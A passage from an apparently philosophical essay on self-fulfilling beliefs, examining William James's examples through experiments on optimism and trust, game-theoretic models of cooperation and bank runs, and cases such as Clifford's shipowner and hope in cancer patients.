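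The feedback changed people's expectations considerably but barely affected their scores. In the last experiment, the pessimists did better, but they had also done better on the practice test. When Tenney and colleagues adjusted for the practice scores, the difference was no longer statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced it.

These results give a rough slope for the chance function. In the age test, expectations differed by 21.9 points and scores by 3.3, so each extra point of confidence raised scores by about 0.15 of a point. In the first maths test, the slope was 0.06. Observers expected a much steeper slope. A new group of 60, who knew exactly how optimistic each group in the age test had been, predicted a difference of 14.1 points, a slope of about 0.64. Only 102 people took the age test, so the true slope could be anywhere from slightly negative to about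 0.4. The data rule out the slope the observers expected but are compatible with a modest benefit.

Optimism did make people try for longer. In another experiment, 310 people searched for Waldo, a character hidden in crowded drawings, and could give up on any of the 12 pictures. The researchers told some that they would probably beat 75% of the others, and the rest that they would probably finish in the bottom quarter. On average, the optimists searched for 15.0 minutes and found Waldo 5.6 times, while the pessimists searched for 12.4 minutes and found him 5.3 times. The difference in how often they found him was not significant.

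Tenney and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the same pattern. Thérèse Bouffard-Bouchard gave 64 undergraduates false feedback about how they compared with their peers on a verbal task. Those with higher self-efficacy completed more problems but did not get more of them right. Researchers who claim that self-efficacy improves performance often measure something like a semester's grades, which reflect effort and persistence as well as skill.

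Most of the volunteers were paid less than a dollar to take online tests that lasted a few minutes, and none had reason to be afraid. Tenney and colleagues say it would be reckless to conclude that optimism never helps. For example, it can lead people to try things they turn out to be good at, which a test that everyone has to take cannot show.

### Expecting success and picturing it

Rioux's account of hope raises the different empirical question of whether thinking about success helps someone who doesn't expect it. In 1890, James distinguished imagining a thing from believing in its existence, and Gabriele Oettingen has built a research programme on the same distinction. She uses "expectation" for a judgement that success is likely and "positive fantasy" for a pleasant daydream about success.

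Oettingen and Mayer (2002), in *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, asked 83 male students in Munich how likely they were to find an adequate job, and how often they had positive and negative daydreams about starting work. Two years later, the researchers reached 40 of them. Those who had expected a job had received more offers and earned more. Those with the most positive daydreams had sent out fewer applications, received fewer offers and earned less. Students with better prospects presumably expected more, so the first result has the same weakness as the correlations in sport. It is harder to explain the second result by students' prospects, because those who daydreamed happily also tended to have higher expectations, yet they did worse.

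In *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, Kappes and Oettingen (2011) induced daydreams experimentally. They asked 164 female students to imagine wearing beautiful high-heeled shoes. Half then imagined how much everyone admired them, while the other half questioned whether the shoes were really so wonderful. Systolic blood pressure, which tends to rise when people prepare for effort, fell by about 1.7 points in the first group and rose by 0.2 in the second. Kappes and Oettingen call this effect "rather small". In their second study, 50 students imagined either winning a $200 essay prize or things not going so well. Those who imagined winning felt less energetic, scoring 2.18 on a five-point scale against 2.75 for the others.

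In a third study, 49 students daydreamed about the coming week. Some were told to imagine that everything would go really well, and the others could imagine whatever they liked. The 40 who came back a week later rated how the week had gone, and the ideal-week group averaged 5.74, against 6.57 for the others. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rating included questions about disappointment and about whether the week had gone better or worse than the student had imagined. A student who had pictured a perfect week would probably answer those questions less favourably even after getting just as much done.

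Kappes and Oettingen report that people who pictured themselves playing darts perfectly scored lower than people who pictured missing and correcting their aim. Oettingen and Mayer describe a 1981 experiment by Steven Sherman and colleagues in which people imagined either succeeding or failing at a word puzzle. Those who imagined success then did worse than those who imagined failure, but the result reversed when people also had to say beforehand how well they expected to do. Making a forecast seems to change the effect of imagining success, though it is unclear why. Perhaps it makes people consider what success would take.

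This does not refute Rioux, because her marathon runner, Betsy, pictures the finish and then looks for a coach, whereas the students with the high heels had nothing to plan. The hope Rioux describes is closer to what Oettingen calls mental contrasting, or picturing a desired future and then the obstacles to it. Oettingen, Mayer and Sevincer (2009) found that mental contrasting gives people the energy to commit when they have high expectations of success. That condition is a problem for the smoker with a 0.25 chance, who turned to hope because she could not honestly expect to succeed. The darts result suggests that the climber should think about where to put his feet, not about standing safely on the far side.

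### What teachers expect of their pupils

In James's example of the friend, the belief works through another person's response. Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1968. According to Learning Spy's *20 psychological principles for teachers #11 Expectations*, they gave the pupils of a school a disguised IQ test and told the teachers that certain children were likely to spurt ahead that year. In fact, they had picked these children, about 20% of the school, at random. At the end of the year, the chosen pupils had gained about 0.35 standard deviations more than their classmates. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores are spread.

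The experiment became famous, but the result did not hold up well. Wineburg (1987) judged the evidence for an effect on IQ equivocal even in the original study. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021), Rosenthal repeated the test at a school in another part of the country and found no sign that children did better when their teachers had high expectations of them. Only slightly more than a third of replications found an effect. If expectations did nothing, one would expect about one replication in twenty to succeed by luck. A third would be consistent with a real effect so small that most experiments miss it, although researchers' reluctance to publish failures could also raise the proportion.

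In *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Jussim and Harber (2005) reviewed 35 years of research and found that self-fulfilling prophecies occur in classrooms, but that their effects are typically small, do not build up much from one year or teacher to the next, and may be more likely to fade than to grow. They thought that powerful effects may occur among pupils from stigmatised groups. In a later summary, *Teacher Expectations*, Jussim (2007) likewise calls the effects typically small but occasionally large.

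Teachers' expectations still predict how pupils will do, and Jussim and Harber suggest that this may be mainly because the expectations are accurate. A teacher who has read a girl's good essays expects her to write more of them. As with the confident athletes, past success may explain both the confidence and the later success, but here the teacher is the one who is confident.

The classroom findings make James's claim about the friend less certain without contradicting it. A teacher has a whole year to treat a child as promising, yet this usually makes little difference to the child's results. But a stranger's feelings may be much easier to influence than a test score, since a friendly greeting is itself a reason to like somebody.

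### How steep the climber's chance function is

The threshold climber has two self-supporting credences, 0.1 and 0.9. Between them, his chance of success rises by as much as his credence, so the average slope of his chance function is exactly 1. If the slope is below 1 everywhere, a climber has only one self-supporting credence, so once he knows his chance function, he can't choose between several based on what he wants.

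The slopes of 0.15 and 0.06 in the experiments by Tenney and colleagues are far below that. If we draw a straight line through the results of the age test, only an expectation of about 39% would have matched its own result. Both groups expected more than 39%, and the expectation of the group told to expect 30% was closer to it.

But the feedback in that test only moved people's average expectations between 44% and 66%, whereas James compares a man who is sure with a man who is trembling. The chance of success could barely change with confidence in the middle range and drop sharply where panic begins. *Self-Efficacy and Social Demand* (1982) gives some support for this. It reports that when Bandura and his colleagues induced different levels of self-efficacy, people with higher levels performed better and felt less fear. Bandura's theory, though, is about activities that are "subjectively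 threatening but in fact relatively safe". Someone terrified of a harmless snake is physically able to pick it up, and only fear stops him. If the climber would clear the gap every time on flat ground, fear is the main danger and James is right. If the gap is close to the limit of what his legs can do, calming him down will help much less.

Research on self-talk, the things athletes say to themselves to direct or encourage their efforts, suggests how large the effect of confidence might be. *Self-Talk and Sports Performance* combines 32 studies and finds an average improvement of about 0.48 standard deviations. Suppose the lengths of a climber's jumps follow a bell curve. An improvement of that size would raise his chance of clearing a gap from 50% to 68%, or from 2% to 6% if the gap were much wider. To go from 10% to 90%, as the threshold climber does, he would need an improvement of about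 2.6 standard deviations, more than five times as large. Self-talk also helped less with large movements, such as a leap, than with fine ones, though it helped more with new tasks than with familiar ones. And it can include reminders about technique, which would help even a climber with no confidence.

Confidence is more likely to make a large difference where success depends on not giving up. Imagine a job-seeker who has a 10% chance with each application. If he sends 5, he has a 41% chance of at least one offer, and if he sends 20, he has an 88% chance. If believing his chance is 41% leads him to send 5, and believing it is 88% leads him to send 20, either belief would be correct. As in James's leap, the belief helps make itself true, here through persistence rather than steady legs. But this requires confidence to quadruple his effort, and in the search for Waldo it increased effort by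 only a fifth. Confidence might matter more over several months of rejections, when a doubter has many more occasions to stop, but its effect might also wear off, as the effects of teachers' expectations often do.

Confidence can lower the chance of success when it takes the place of care. A climber who is sure of himself the evening before may pack less rope, and on the ledge he may not look for a narrower place to cross. Confidence therefore hurts his chances while he is preparing and deciding, and helps them, perhaps only slightly, once he has committed himself to the jump. Tenney's volunteers gave Jane much the same advice when they told her to be accurate about her plans and optimistic about her work. This advice is hard to follow because people cannot readily switch from doubt in the evening to certainty in the morning. If the climber becomes certain too early, he may jump when he should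 have stayed where he was. Suppose that confidence would raise his chance of landing from 0.3 to 0.4, but he would have a 0.6 chance of rescue if he stayed. If confidence led him to jump, it would lower his chance of survival from 0.6 to 0.4, even though it improved his jump.

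## Trust that makes cooperation possible

Confidence in oneself may add only a little to a jump, but James's train passengers can do nothing about the robbery unless they trust one another. We can work out how much trust they need by treating the robbery as a game in the economists' sense, where each person's result depends on the others' choices as well as his own.

### The train in numbers

Suppose twenty passengers can overpower the robbers only if they all rise at once. A passenger who stays seated loses his wallet, worth 100. If everyone rises, nobody loses anything. The robbers shoot anyone who rises while another passenger stays seated, which counts as a loss of 1,000.

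Let *q* be a passenger's credence that all nineteen others will rise. If he rises, he loses 1,000 with probability 1 − *q*, so his expected loss is 1,000 × (1 − *q*). If he sits, he loses 100 whatever the others do, because the resistance fails without him. So he should rise only if 1,000 × (1 − *q*) is less than 100, which requires *q* to be above 0.9.

This condition is demanding because it concerns all nineteen at once. If each of them independently has a 0.99 chance of rising, the chance that they all rise is 0.99^19, or about 0.83. A passenger who thinks each of his neighbours 99% reliable should therefore stay in his seat. At 0.995 each, the chance is about 0.91, which is just enough. James describes his passengers as "individually brave enough", but a carriage full of people who each lose their nerve only once in a hundred times would still be robbed. They would do better if they tended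 to be brave or lose their nerve together, as the members of a rugby team might. The chance that they all rise could then be close to the chance that any given passenger does.

Now suppose that every passenger has a credence of 0.8 that all the others will rise. Each works out that rising has an expected loss of 200, against 100 for sitting, so they all sit. Their optimism turns out to be wrong because it is too weak to make them rise. If they all had a credence of 0.95, they would all rise.

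So if the passengers share a credence *x*, the chance function is 0 when *x* is below 0.9 and 1 when it is above. Only credences of 0 and 1 support themselves. The function is like the one for the climber with a threshold, except that twenty people must share *x*. One passenger's credence doesn't change the chance, so he should base it on the evidence.

Trust cannot make up for unreliability either. If each passenger, however willing, has a one-in-a-hundred chance of freezing at the last moment, the chance that nineteen others will all rise is only 0.83, even with complete trust. Passengers who know this will sit, so the hopeful credence is no longer self-fulfilling.

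Economists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if each keeps to his post. Each party does best by cooperating if the others do and by holding back if they do not. If sitting costs *c* and a failed attempt costs *L*, a passenger should rise only if *q* is above 1 − c/L, so passengers need less trust in one another when the robbers take more. If the robbers took 500 from each passenger, passengers would need to be a little over 50% sure of one another to resist. If the robbers took only 10, passengers would need to be more than 99% sure.

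The passengers could also talk. In this game nobody has a motive to lie about his intentions, because a passenger who urges the others to rise and then stays seated still loses his wallet. His urging is therefore some evidence that he means to rise. Everyone hears it at once, so each passenger also learns that the others have heard it. Robbers protect their advantage by ordering the carriage to keep quiet.

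### When sitting pays

James's train passengers have a reason to rise against the robbers because the resistance needs every one of them. Suppose instead that nineteen of the twenty are enough, and that each passenger who rises gets bruises as bad as losing 10, even when the resistance succeeds. A passenger who is certain that all the others will rise should now stay in his seat, because he will keep his wallet either way and avoid the bruises. If everyone trusts everyone else completely and cares only about his own wallet and bruises, nobody rises.

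The one exception is when exactly eighteen others rise. As the nineteenth man, he loses 10 by rising and 100 by sitting, but he can seldom count on being in that position. If each of the others has a 0.99 chance of rising, he loses about 17 on average by sitting and about 25 by rising. With these stakes, sitting also has the lower average loss at every other chance, as long as the others' chances of rising are independent and equal.

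A prisoner's dilemma has no such exception. Each party does better by holding back, whatever the others do, although they would all be better off if they all cooperated. Suppose that each passenger who resists unnerves the robbers, so that they take 5 less from everybody in the carriage, but that resisting costs him 30. If all twenty passengers sit, each loses 100. If all twenty resist, the robbers take nothing and each passenger loses only 30. But resisting saves any one passenger only 5 and costs him 30, so he is 25 better off sitting, however many others resist.

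He now has the same reason to sit whatever he believes about the others, even if you prove to him that the rest of the carriage would fight. He also has a motive to lie, since he gains 5 from every passenger he persuades to resist. Precursive faith can therefore solve an assurance game, but it cannot by itself solve a prisoner's dilemma, where people need different incentives, such as a penalty for sitting, or different motives. Anyone who recommends trust to a group, such as a trade union or rival AI developers, first has to establish which game its members are playing.

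### People who match what they expect of others

Economists have had volunteers play such games for money and found that many people do have different motives. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, put 140 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 of a token to every member, including the student who contributed it, so the group received 1.6 tokens in total. If everybody contributed everything, each would end up with 32 tokens instead of 20, but each student earned the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others did.

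The students filled in a table with how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. They knew that a random draw could make these answers count for real money. Fifty-five per cent were "conditional cooperators", who gave more when others gave more, and 23% were free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 12% raised their contributions up to a point and then lowered them, and the remaining 10% fitted no pattern.

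A student who wants to match the others exactly is in something like an assurance game, even though the monetary payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. He wants to contribute if they do but not otherwise, so his choice depends on what he expects them to do. The same students also played ten rounds in groups that the researchers reshuffled each time, and before seeing each result they stated how much they expected the others to contribute. A student who expected one more token from the others gave about two-thirds of a token more, even after accounting for what his table predicted. Part of that link may come from generous people assuming that others are generous too. The tables are better evidence that expectations affect contributions, because in them students responded to contributions that the researchers had specified.

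Contributions in this experiment began at about 8 tokens on average and fell in all six sessions, and the students came to expect less from one another. Fischbacher and Gächter traced the decline to the students' wish to give somewhat less than the others. On average, the students' tables come close to a rule of giving 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 of a token for each token that the others give. If everyone follows this rule and at first expects 10 tokens, they give 5.2. If they then expect 5.2, they give 3.2, and after that 2.3. Only an expectation of about 1.7 tokens out of 20 would lead them to give what they expect.

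In a computer simulation, Fischbacher and Gächter replaced the students with players who contributed exactly what they expected others to contribute, but who revised those expectations as the students had. Contributions then stayed level, so the students' way of revising their expectations does not by itself explain the decline. The students began with more trust than their willingness to cooperate could sustain, and no amount of initial trust would have kept contributions from falling. Contributions also decline without free riders, in a simulated group made up entirely of people who only partly match what others give.

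The free riders would do no harm on James's train. A selfish passenger who is sure the others will resist the robbers has as much reason to rise as a generous one, because otherwise he would lose his own wallet.

### Whether trusting people makes them trustworthy

Trust between two people is simpler, because only one of them has to go first. In *The Self-Fulfilling Property of Trust*, Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo (2007) looked for "trust responsiveness", the tendency to repay trust because you believe somebody has placed it in you. Eighty people in Oxford, most of them students, played a game in pairs. If the truster trusted and the trustee repaid the trust, each gained £3. If the trustee did not repay it, the trustee gained £4.50 and the truster lost £3. A trustee who cared only about money would therefore never repay.

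The experiment had three versions, which differed in what happened if the truster declined to trust. In the "gratuitous" version, the trustee got £3 anyway, so trusting him did him no favour. In the "kind" version, he got nothing, so he stood to gain from being trusted. The "needy" version was like the kind one, except that a truster who declined also lost £1.50, and so had a pressing reason to rely on the trustee.

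Each truster first stated how likely he thought his trustee was to repay. The researchers then showed each trustee the average of three other trusters' estimates, and the trustee guessed what his own partner had said. They withheld the partner's own figure because a truster who expected them to share it might have exaggerated his confidence to flatter the trustee.

Trustees repaid in 27% of the gratuitous games, 40% of the kind ones and 52% of the needy ones. They were also more likely to repay if they guessed that their partner expected it. About 12% of those who guessed that their partner had put the chance of repayment below 10% repaid, compared with more than three-quarters of those who guessed above 70%. Bacharach and colleagues fitted a curve to each version and estimated that a trustee who thought his partner had no confidence in him would repay about 21% of the time in all three.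 If he thought his partner was certain of him, the estimate was 70% in the kind version and 92% in the needy one. In the gratuitous version, the trustee's belief about his partner's confidence made no significant difference.

The honesty may have come first. An honest trustee may assume that other people expect honesty, so that his guess about their expectations comes from his own character. Bacharach and colleagues reply that this would give the same curve in every version, and they found different ones. The reply is partly convincing, but people may find it easier to assume that others share their honesty in some situations than in others, and the difference between the kind and needy curves was only just statistically significant.

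Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales (2009), in *Is Mistrust Self-Fulfilling?*, largely avoided this problem by telling the receiver what the sender expected. In their game, the sender can leave a sum of money to the receiver, who then decides how much to give back. Earlier in the session, participants had said how much they would expect to get back. The researchers chose as senders some who had said less than $10 and some who had said more than $70, and told each receiver his sender's figure. Receivers who saw that little was expected of them behaved less trustworthily. A sender who expected little would then get little, and could conclude that he had judged people correctly.

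If the trustee perceives the truster's confidence accurately, the Oxford curves are chance functions, and we can look for self-supporting credences. The kind version has only one, at about 0.39. The truster there stands to win or lose £3, so he needs a chance above 0.5 to profit on average, and trusting at 0.39 loses money. In the needy version the self-supporting credence is about 0.85, and the truster needs a chance of only 0.25. Yet trusters in that version put the chance at just 0.32 on average. They could have been much more confident and still been right, provided that the trustees knew how confident they were.

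They would not have needed James's permission to get there. At a known confidence of 0.32, the curve gives a repayment rate of 46%. If a truster raised his credence to match and let this be known, the rate would rise to 58%. Repeating the adjustment would take it to 67%, and so on towards 85%. Following the evidence would lead him to the hopeful credence, because the curve has no second, pessimistic stable point. The exact figures deserve little weight, since the needy curve is based on 48 plays for a few pounds each. But they suggest that being trusted affects people a good deal more than self-confidence affected volunteers' scores in the tests of optimism.

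### Deciding to trust

Philosophers call trusting someone in order to make him more trustworthy "therapeutic trust", which H. J. N. Horsburgh described in a 1960 essay. Parents practise it when they leave a teenager in charge of the house for a weekend, partly because they think this will make him more responsible.

Pettit (2004), in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*, makes this effect part of his definition of trust. To trust someone in the full sense is to rely on him openly, expecting that this will give him more reason to prove reliable. Your reliance may give him that reason because he is trustworthy, or because he wants people to think well of him and your trust shows him that you do. In an earlier essay, Pettit called this second possibility "the cunning of trust". Wanting to be well thought of is not a particularly noble motive, but it can make people act as trustworthy people do.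 This mechanism requires the trustee to care what you think, so it should be weak between strangers who will never meet again, and Pettit doubts that it can support trust between people who know each other only through the internet.

Richard Holton argues that we can trust someone without believing that they will come through. He imagines a shopkeeper who learns that her new assistant has been convicted of petty theft and has to decide whether to let him handle the till. She can decide to trust him without believing that he is honest, perhaps because she wants to give him a chance or thinks that trust is the decent way to treat him. For Holton, relying on something means making plans on the supposition that it will happen, much as the smoker plans around quitting while she still doubts that she will manage it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust notes that many philosophers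 agree with him that we can rely on something without believing it will happen.

Others hold that trust always includes a belief in the other person's trustworthiness, and that the shopkeeper is only taking a risk. McLeod (2020), in *Notes to Trust*, points out that even on the view that we cannot trust at will, therapeutic trust needs some evidence, perhaps only a little, that the person will prove trustworthy. The disagreement is partly about the word "trust", but it matters in practice because the assistant may respond to what he thinks the shopkeeper believes.

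In the experiments, trustees repaid more often when they thought the truster expected them to. So if the shopkeeper tells her assistant that she is letting him use the till in the hope of improving his character, she reveals her doubts and may weaken the effect she is counting on. If she hides her doubts, she is deceiving him for his own good. She can partly avoid this problem by relying on him in a way that requires a sacrifice from her, since the Oxford trustees responded most strongly to a partner who needed them. She can also tell him what she expects *of* him without claiming to predict what he will do. A parent who says "I expect you to be home by eleven" is setting a standard, and the teenager can want to meet it while knowing that his parents are nervous.

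James's case of friendship is much easier than the shopkeeper's because there is so little to lose. Suppose that a snub is worth −1 to me, a friendship 9, and standing aloof 0. Then I should be friendly if my credence that you will respond is above 0.1, whereas a passenger on the train needs a credence above 0.9 before he stands up. If I greet you warmly while doubting that you will respond, I am trusting you in Holton's sense.

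My warmth might work less well if you could tell that I doubted it would work. But a stranger has no reason to read a friendly greeting as a prediction, so my low confidence isn't visible the way a sender's stated expectation was. Later I have more to lose and need to be surer of you, but by then I usually have evidence, much of it from the small risks I took at the start.

Friends take some things on trust that trust cannot make true. Horsburgh also discussed dilemmas in which loyalty and evidence conflict, as when a friend claims to be innocent of something despite evidence against her. My faith in her may encourage her to be honest from now on, but it cannot affect whether she did it.

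### Distrust that makes itself true

Bank depositors can face the same problem as the passengers. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton made the example famous in a 1948 essay, which introduced the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy". He imagined a flourishing bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank, which has lent most of it out, really cannot pay. For Merton, a self-fulfilling prophecy begins as a false account of a situation and prompts behaviour that makes it true. He added that whoever spread the falsehood will then cite the result as proof of having been right all along.

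To see how much trust the depositors need, suppose there are a hundred of them, each with 1,000 in the bank. The bank keeps 20,000 in cash and has lent the other 80,000 to sound borrowers, who will repay 90,000 in a year. If it has to call in the loans at once, it recovers only 40,000. If everyone waits, each depositor gets 1,050 after a year. If everyone tries to withdraw at once, the bank has only 60,000 to hand out, so the first sixty in the queue are paid in full and the other forty get nothing.

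Suppose that a depositor expects the others either all to wait or all to run, and that *q* is his credence that they will wait. If he waits, he can expect 1,050 × q. If he withdraws, he gets 1,000 if the others wait and has a 60% chance of 1,000 if they run, so he can expect 1,000 × q + 600 × (1 − q). Waiting is better only if *q* is above 600/650, or about 0.92. This is an assurance game with nearly the same threshold as the train. A depositor who is 85% sure of the others should withdraw, and if they are all 85% sure, they will all withdraw and the bank will fail even though it was healthy.

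The bank cannot stop a run just by proving that it is healthy. A depositor may believe its accounts and still be right to withdraw his money, because he fears that the other depositors will withdraw theirs. An evidentialist cannot criticise him, because once a queue has formed outside, there is excellent evidence that the bank will fail. A depositor who stays at home out of faith in the others loses his savings. Trust needs much more support than suspicion here, because the bank survives only if the depositors are all more than 92% sure of one another.

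Merton thought that exhortation would do little against such prophecies but that institutions could do a great deal. One of his examples was deposit insurance, which the United States introduced at the federal level in 1933, after thousands of banks had failed. Runs by insured depositors then became rare. The insurer promises to repay depositors, up to a fixed limit, if their bank fails. With insurance, a depositor in the earlier example who waits gets his 1,000 from the insurer if the others run, and 1,050 if they do not. Withdrawing never gets him more than 1,000, so he should wait whatever he expects the others to do, and the threshold of 0.92 no longer applies.

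Deposit insurance gives depositors the confidence that would have saved an uninsured bank, without requiring them to believe ahead of the evidence. Each depositor can find out what the law promises, and can see that his neighbours have the same promise and so no reason to run. Since few people run, the insurer seldom has to pay because of panic alone. This depends on depositors trusting the insurer, which is why governments usually stand behind such schemes. People with deposits above the limit still have a reason to run if they expect others to. Fully insured depositors, meanwhile, have little reason to care whether their bank lends recklessly, so the government has to inspect the banks.

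A railway cannot insure its passengers in the same way, since money does little for someone who has been shot. But it could put armed guards on the train to make a failed attempt less dangerous. If a passenger who rose without full support lost 200 instead of 1,000, he would need to be only a little over 50% sure that the others would rise too. The shared credence of 0.8 that kept all twenty passengers seated would then be enough for them to rise.

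## Where wishful thinking begins

Deposit insurance gives people good evidence for trusting their bank. Many hopeful people have no such evidence. Some of them are right to be confident anyway, while others are deceiving themselves. Wishful thinking means believing something because one wants it to be true, when believing it does not make it likely enough.

Wanting something to be true doesn't by itself make the belief wishful. A woman who wants her son's plane to have landed reads on the airport's website that it has, and believes it. She would also have believed a report of a delay, so her wish isn't why she believes. The threshold climber does believe partly because he wants to live, but his credence of 0.9 gives him a 90% chance, so his wish has only led him to one of two credences that fit the facts. The climber whose chance of landing is 0.3 + 0.5x is a mixed case. If he talks himself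 up to 0.9, his chance is only 75%. Counting the effect of his confidence, the facts support a credence of 0.6, and the other 0.3 comes from wanting to live.

People would not necessarily judge better if they wanted nothing. Marc, the student who decided that he would never do well at statistics, misjudged his ability even though he had no wish to fail. James went further and said that desire itself brings some truths about, in a passage of his lecture that the University of Notre Dame's *Take a Leap of Faith* reprints. But desire has this effect only through what people do, so a man who longs for a stranger's friendship but stays in his corner won't gain it.

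### Five tests

Five questions help to tell a justified hopeful belief from a wishful one:

1. Does the outcome depend on the belief, and how strongly?
2. Is there independent evidence of that dependence?
3. Is the confidence larger than the dependence supports?
4. Does the believer keep the confidence out of decisions it does not improve, such as whether to carry a rope?
5. Would contrary evidence still change the belief, and who pays if it is wrong?

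Dependence comes first because a wish cannot help make something true if the chance is the same at every credence. The strength of the dependence matters too. If complete certainty would raise a climber's chance from 0.30 only to 0.35, his self-supporting credence is about 0.32, hardly more than he would have had without any faith. Some people will object that this test condemns harmless comfort, such as a widower's belief that he will see his wife again. The belief has no effect on whether he will, but it may get him through the winter. That comfort is a good reason to want the belief, and perhaps a good reason for his friends not to argue with him, but it isn't a reason to think the belief true.

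We need independent evidence that believing in success helps, because that belief can itself be wishful. Somebody who wants to succeed will also want this to be true, and success stories will seem to confirm it. As Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015) point out in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, finding that nearly all successful entrepreneurs were very optimistic would not show that optimism helped them, because the many who failed may have been just as optimistic. Common sense isn't good evidence here either, since volunteers who predicted the effect of optimism on test scores overestimated it several times over.

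James's climber doesn't need evidence about this particular leap to meet this demand. He has never made such a leap and has no time to run experiments, but he can ask how he behaved in other frightening places, and whether fear or distance stopped him. Requiring proof that confidence would help with the leap itself seems too strict, because nobody could then attempt anything new. If he doesn't know how he behaved before, he has to guess, and the experiments on confidence suggest guessing a small effect.

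People most often go wrong by being too confident, because a real but modest influence seems to justify any amount of faith. A job-seeker may know that cheerful candidates do better in interviews and conclude that he will get the job. But if cheerfulness raises his chance from 0.10 to 0.15, he should still expect to be rejected. An excessive credence can have better results than an accurate one, as it does for the climber with the chance function 0.3 + 0.5x, so his friends may reasonably hope that he is overconfident. He is still mistaken about his chances, and the mistake can hurt him whenever he relies on it for anything other than making the jump.

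A climber who is already certain that he won't fall may leave his rope at home. One objection is that people can't confine a belief to part of their lives. James measured belief by conduct, and we would doubt that a man was certain of landing if we saw him tie himself to a rope first. One answer is that a climber who is only 90% confident of landing doesn't need to confine his belief, because a one-in-ten chance of falling is an excellent reason to carry a rope. Another is that he can pack before he works up his nerve, or let a cautious friend pack for him.

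A belief that depends on its own effects can have weaker effects than the believer supposed, so he needs to take contrary evidence seriously. If no result would change his mind, his confidence no longer depends on how well it is working. But a belief that collapses at the first setback can't help anyone persevere, which is why Morton and Paul allow gritty people to revise their expectations slowly. An entrepreneur can deal with both problems by writing down in January that she will close her shop if it has fewer than 200 regular customers by December. She can then keep going after a bad week in March and still close after a bad year.

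Who suffers when a belief is false is partly a moral question. James, in the same lecture, compares Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound, and adds that our errors are "not such awfully solemn things". That is easier to accept when the believer suffers for his own errors, as the climber does, than when others do, as a general's soldiers usually do. Harm to others makes an error worse, but it doesn't make the belief any less likely to be true. However, someone who keeps the gains and escapes the losses has little reason to look for his own mistakes, so who suffers also affects how far we should trust his evidence.

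### Clifford's shipowner

Clifford's shipowner is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea, and he suspects that it needs an expensive overhaul. According to Queensborough Community College's account of the essay, he talks himself out of his doubts by recalling that the ship has sailed safely many times, trusting in Providence, and refusing to distrust the men who built and repaired it. He comes to believe sincerely that the ship is sound. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance money.

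The shipowner's faith cannot mend the hull, so the narrow thesis doesn't help him. His belief is worse than a wishful belief about the stars, because his confidence makes disaster more likely. Suppose the ship would arrive safely 99% of the time after an overhaul and 80% of the time without one. If he doubts the ship, he pays for the overhaul, and if he is sure of it, he doesn't. His confidence therefore lowers the chance of a safe arrival from 99% to 80%.

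The shipowner does have some evidence. A ship that has survived many voyages is probably better than one that has survived none, although those voyages have also worn her out. He is at fault because he avoids the most important evidence, which he could get by having someone inspect the hull. He also relies on his belief to settle the question on which he most needed his doubts, and the emigrants suffer for his mistake. Clifford insists that the shipowner's sincerity doesn't excuse him, because he acquired his conviction "by stifling his doubts".

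Once the ship is at sea, the captain's position differs from the owner's. If the ship springs a leak, his belief that the crew can keep it afloat until help comes may keep them pumping, and the pumping may save them. The captain would still be wrong to leave the lifeboats lashed down. He and the owner can both believe that the ship will reach port, but with very different justification.

### A patient's belief in recovery

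Friends often tell people with cancer to stay positive, as if hope would help them survive. The wish to survive is as reasonable as any, and it isn't absurd to think that a state of mind could influence the body. But whether it influences survival is a question for doctors and statisticians.

Coyne, Pajak and colleagues (2007), in *Emotional well-being does not predict survival in head and neck cancer patients*, studied 1,093 people in two trials of radiation therapy. They compared the patients' answers to questions about emotional well-being at the start with how long each person lived, allowing for differences in tumours and social circumstances. Emotional well-being did not predict survival, either overall or in any subgroup, but several clinical and demographic factors did. The large number of deaths and the similar treatment of all the patients were advantages of the study. Coyne told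 HealthDay's *Emotional State Doesn't Affect Cancer Survival* (2007) that his team had expected to find an effect and had "exhaustively looked for it".

Other research on the same group of cancers is less clear. *Quality of life data as prognostic indicators of survival in cancer patients*, a review of work from 1982 to 2008, included eight studies of head and neck cancer. Four of them showed no clear link between survival and quality of life, a broader measure that includes physical health. *Health-related quality of life and overall survival* followed 948 patients who had radiotherapy and found that those whose emotional functioning improved between the start of treatment and six months after it tended to live longer. *Quality of life, cognitive, physical and emotional function at diagnosis* (Rogers, Waylen and colleagues, 2020) also reports that emotional function predicts survival.

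These positive findings do not show that cheerfulness keeps people alive, because the disease could explain both the mood and the survival. A patient whose tumour is shrinking has good reason to feel better, and one whose cancer has begun to spread may feel worse before any scan reveals it. The same problem arises with athletes, who may be confident because they are good.

Coyne's negative result has limits too. He measured how patients felt, and a frightened person may still expect to recover. Everyone in the trials had also already agreed to treatment and received much the same care. If hope saves lives by getting people to see a doctor early or finish a gruelling course of radiotherapy, these trials were poorly suited to detecting it. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that a good mood fights the tumour directly than against the idea that hope makes patients take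 better care of themselves.

A patient who expects his belief in recovery to make him well is relying on an effect that researchers have looked for and not reliably found. He has better grounds for believing that he can get through the next week of treatment, since that depends a good deal on him. He can also prepare for being wrong, as the climber does with a rope, by making a will, asking what will happen if the treatment fails, and telling his family what he would want. None of these precautions would be wasted if he recovered. The belief can also hurt other patients, because it implies that those who die had the wrong attitude. Coyne said in a press release from the American Cancer Society (2007) that patients who want therapy or a support group should have it for its emotional and social benefits, but not solely in the hope of living longer.

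### Projects that nobody would have dared to start

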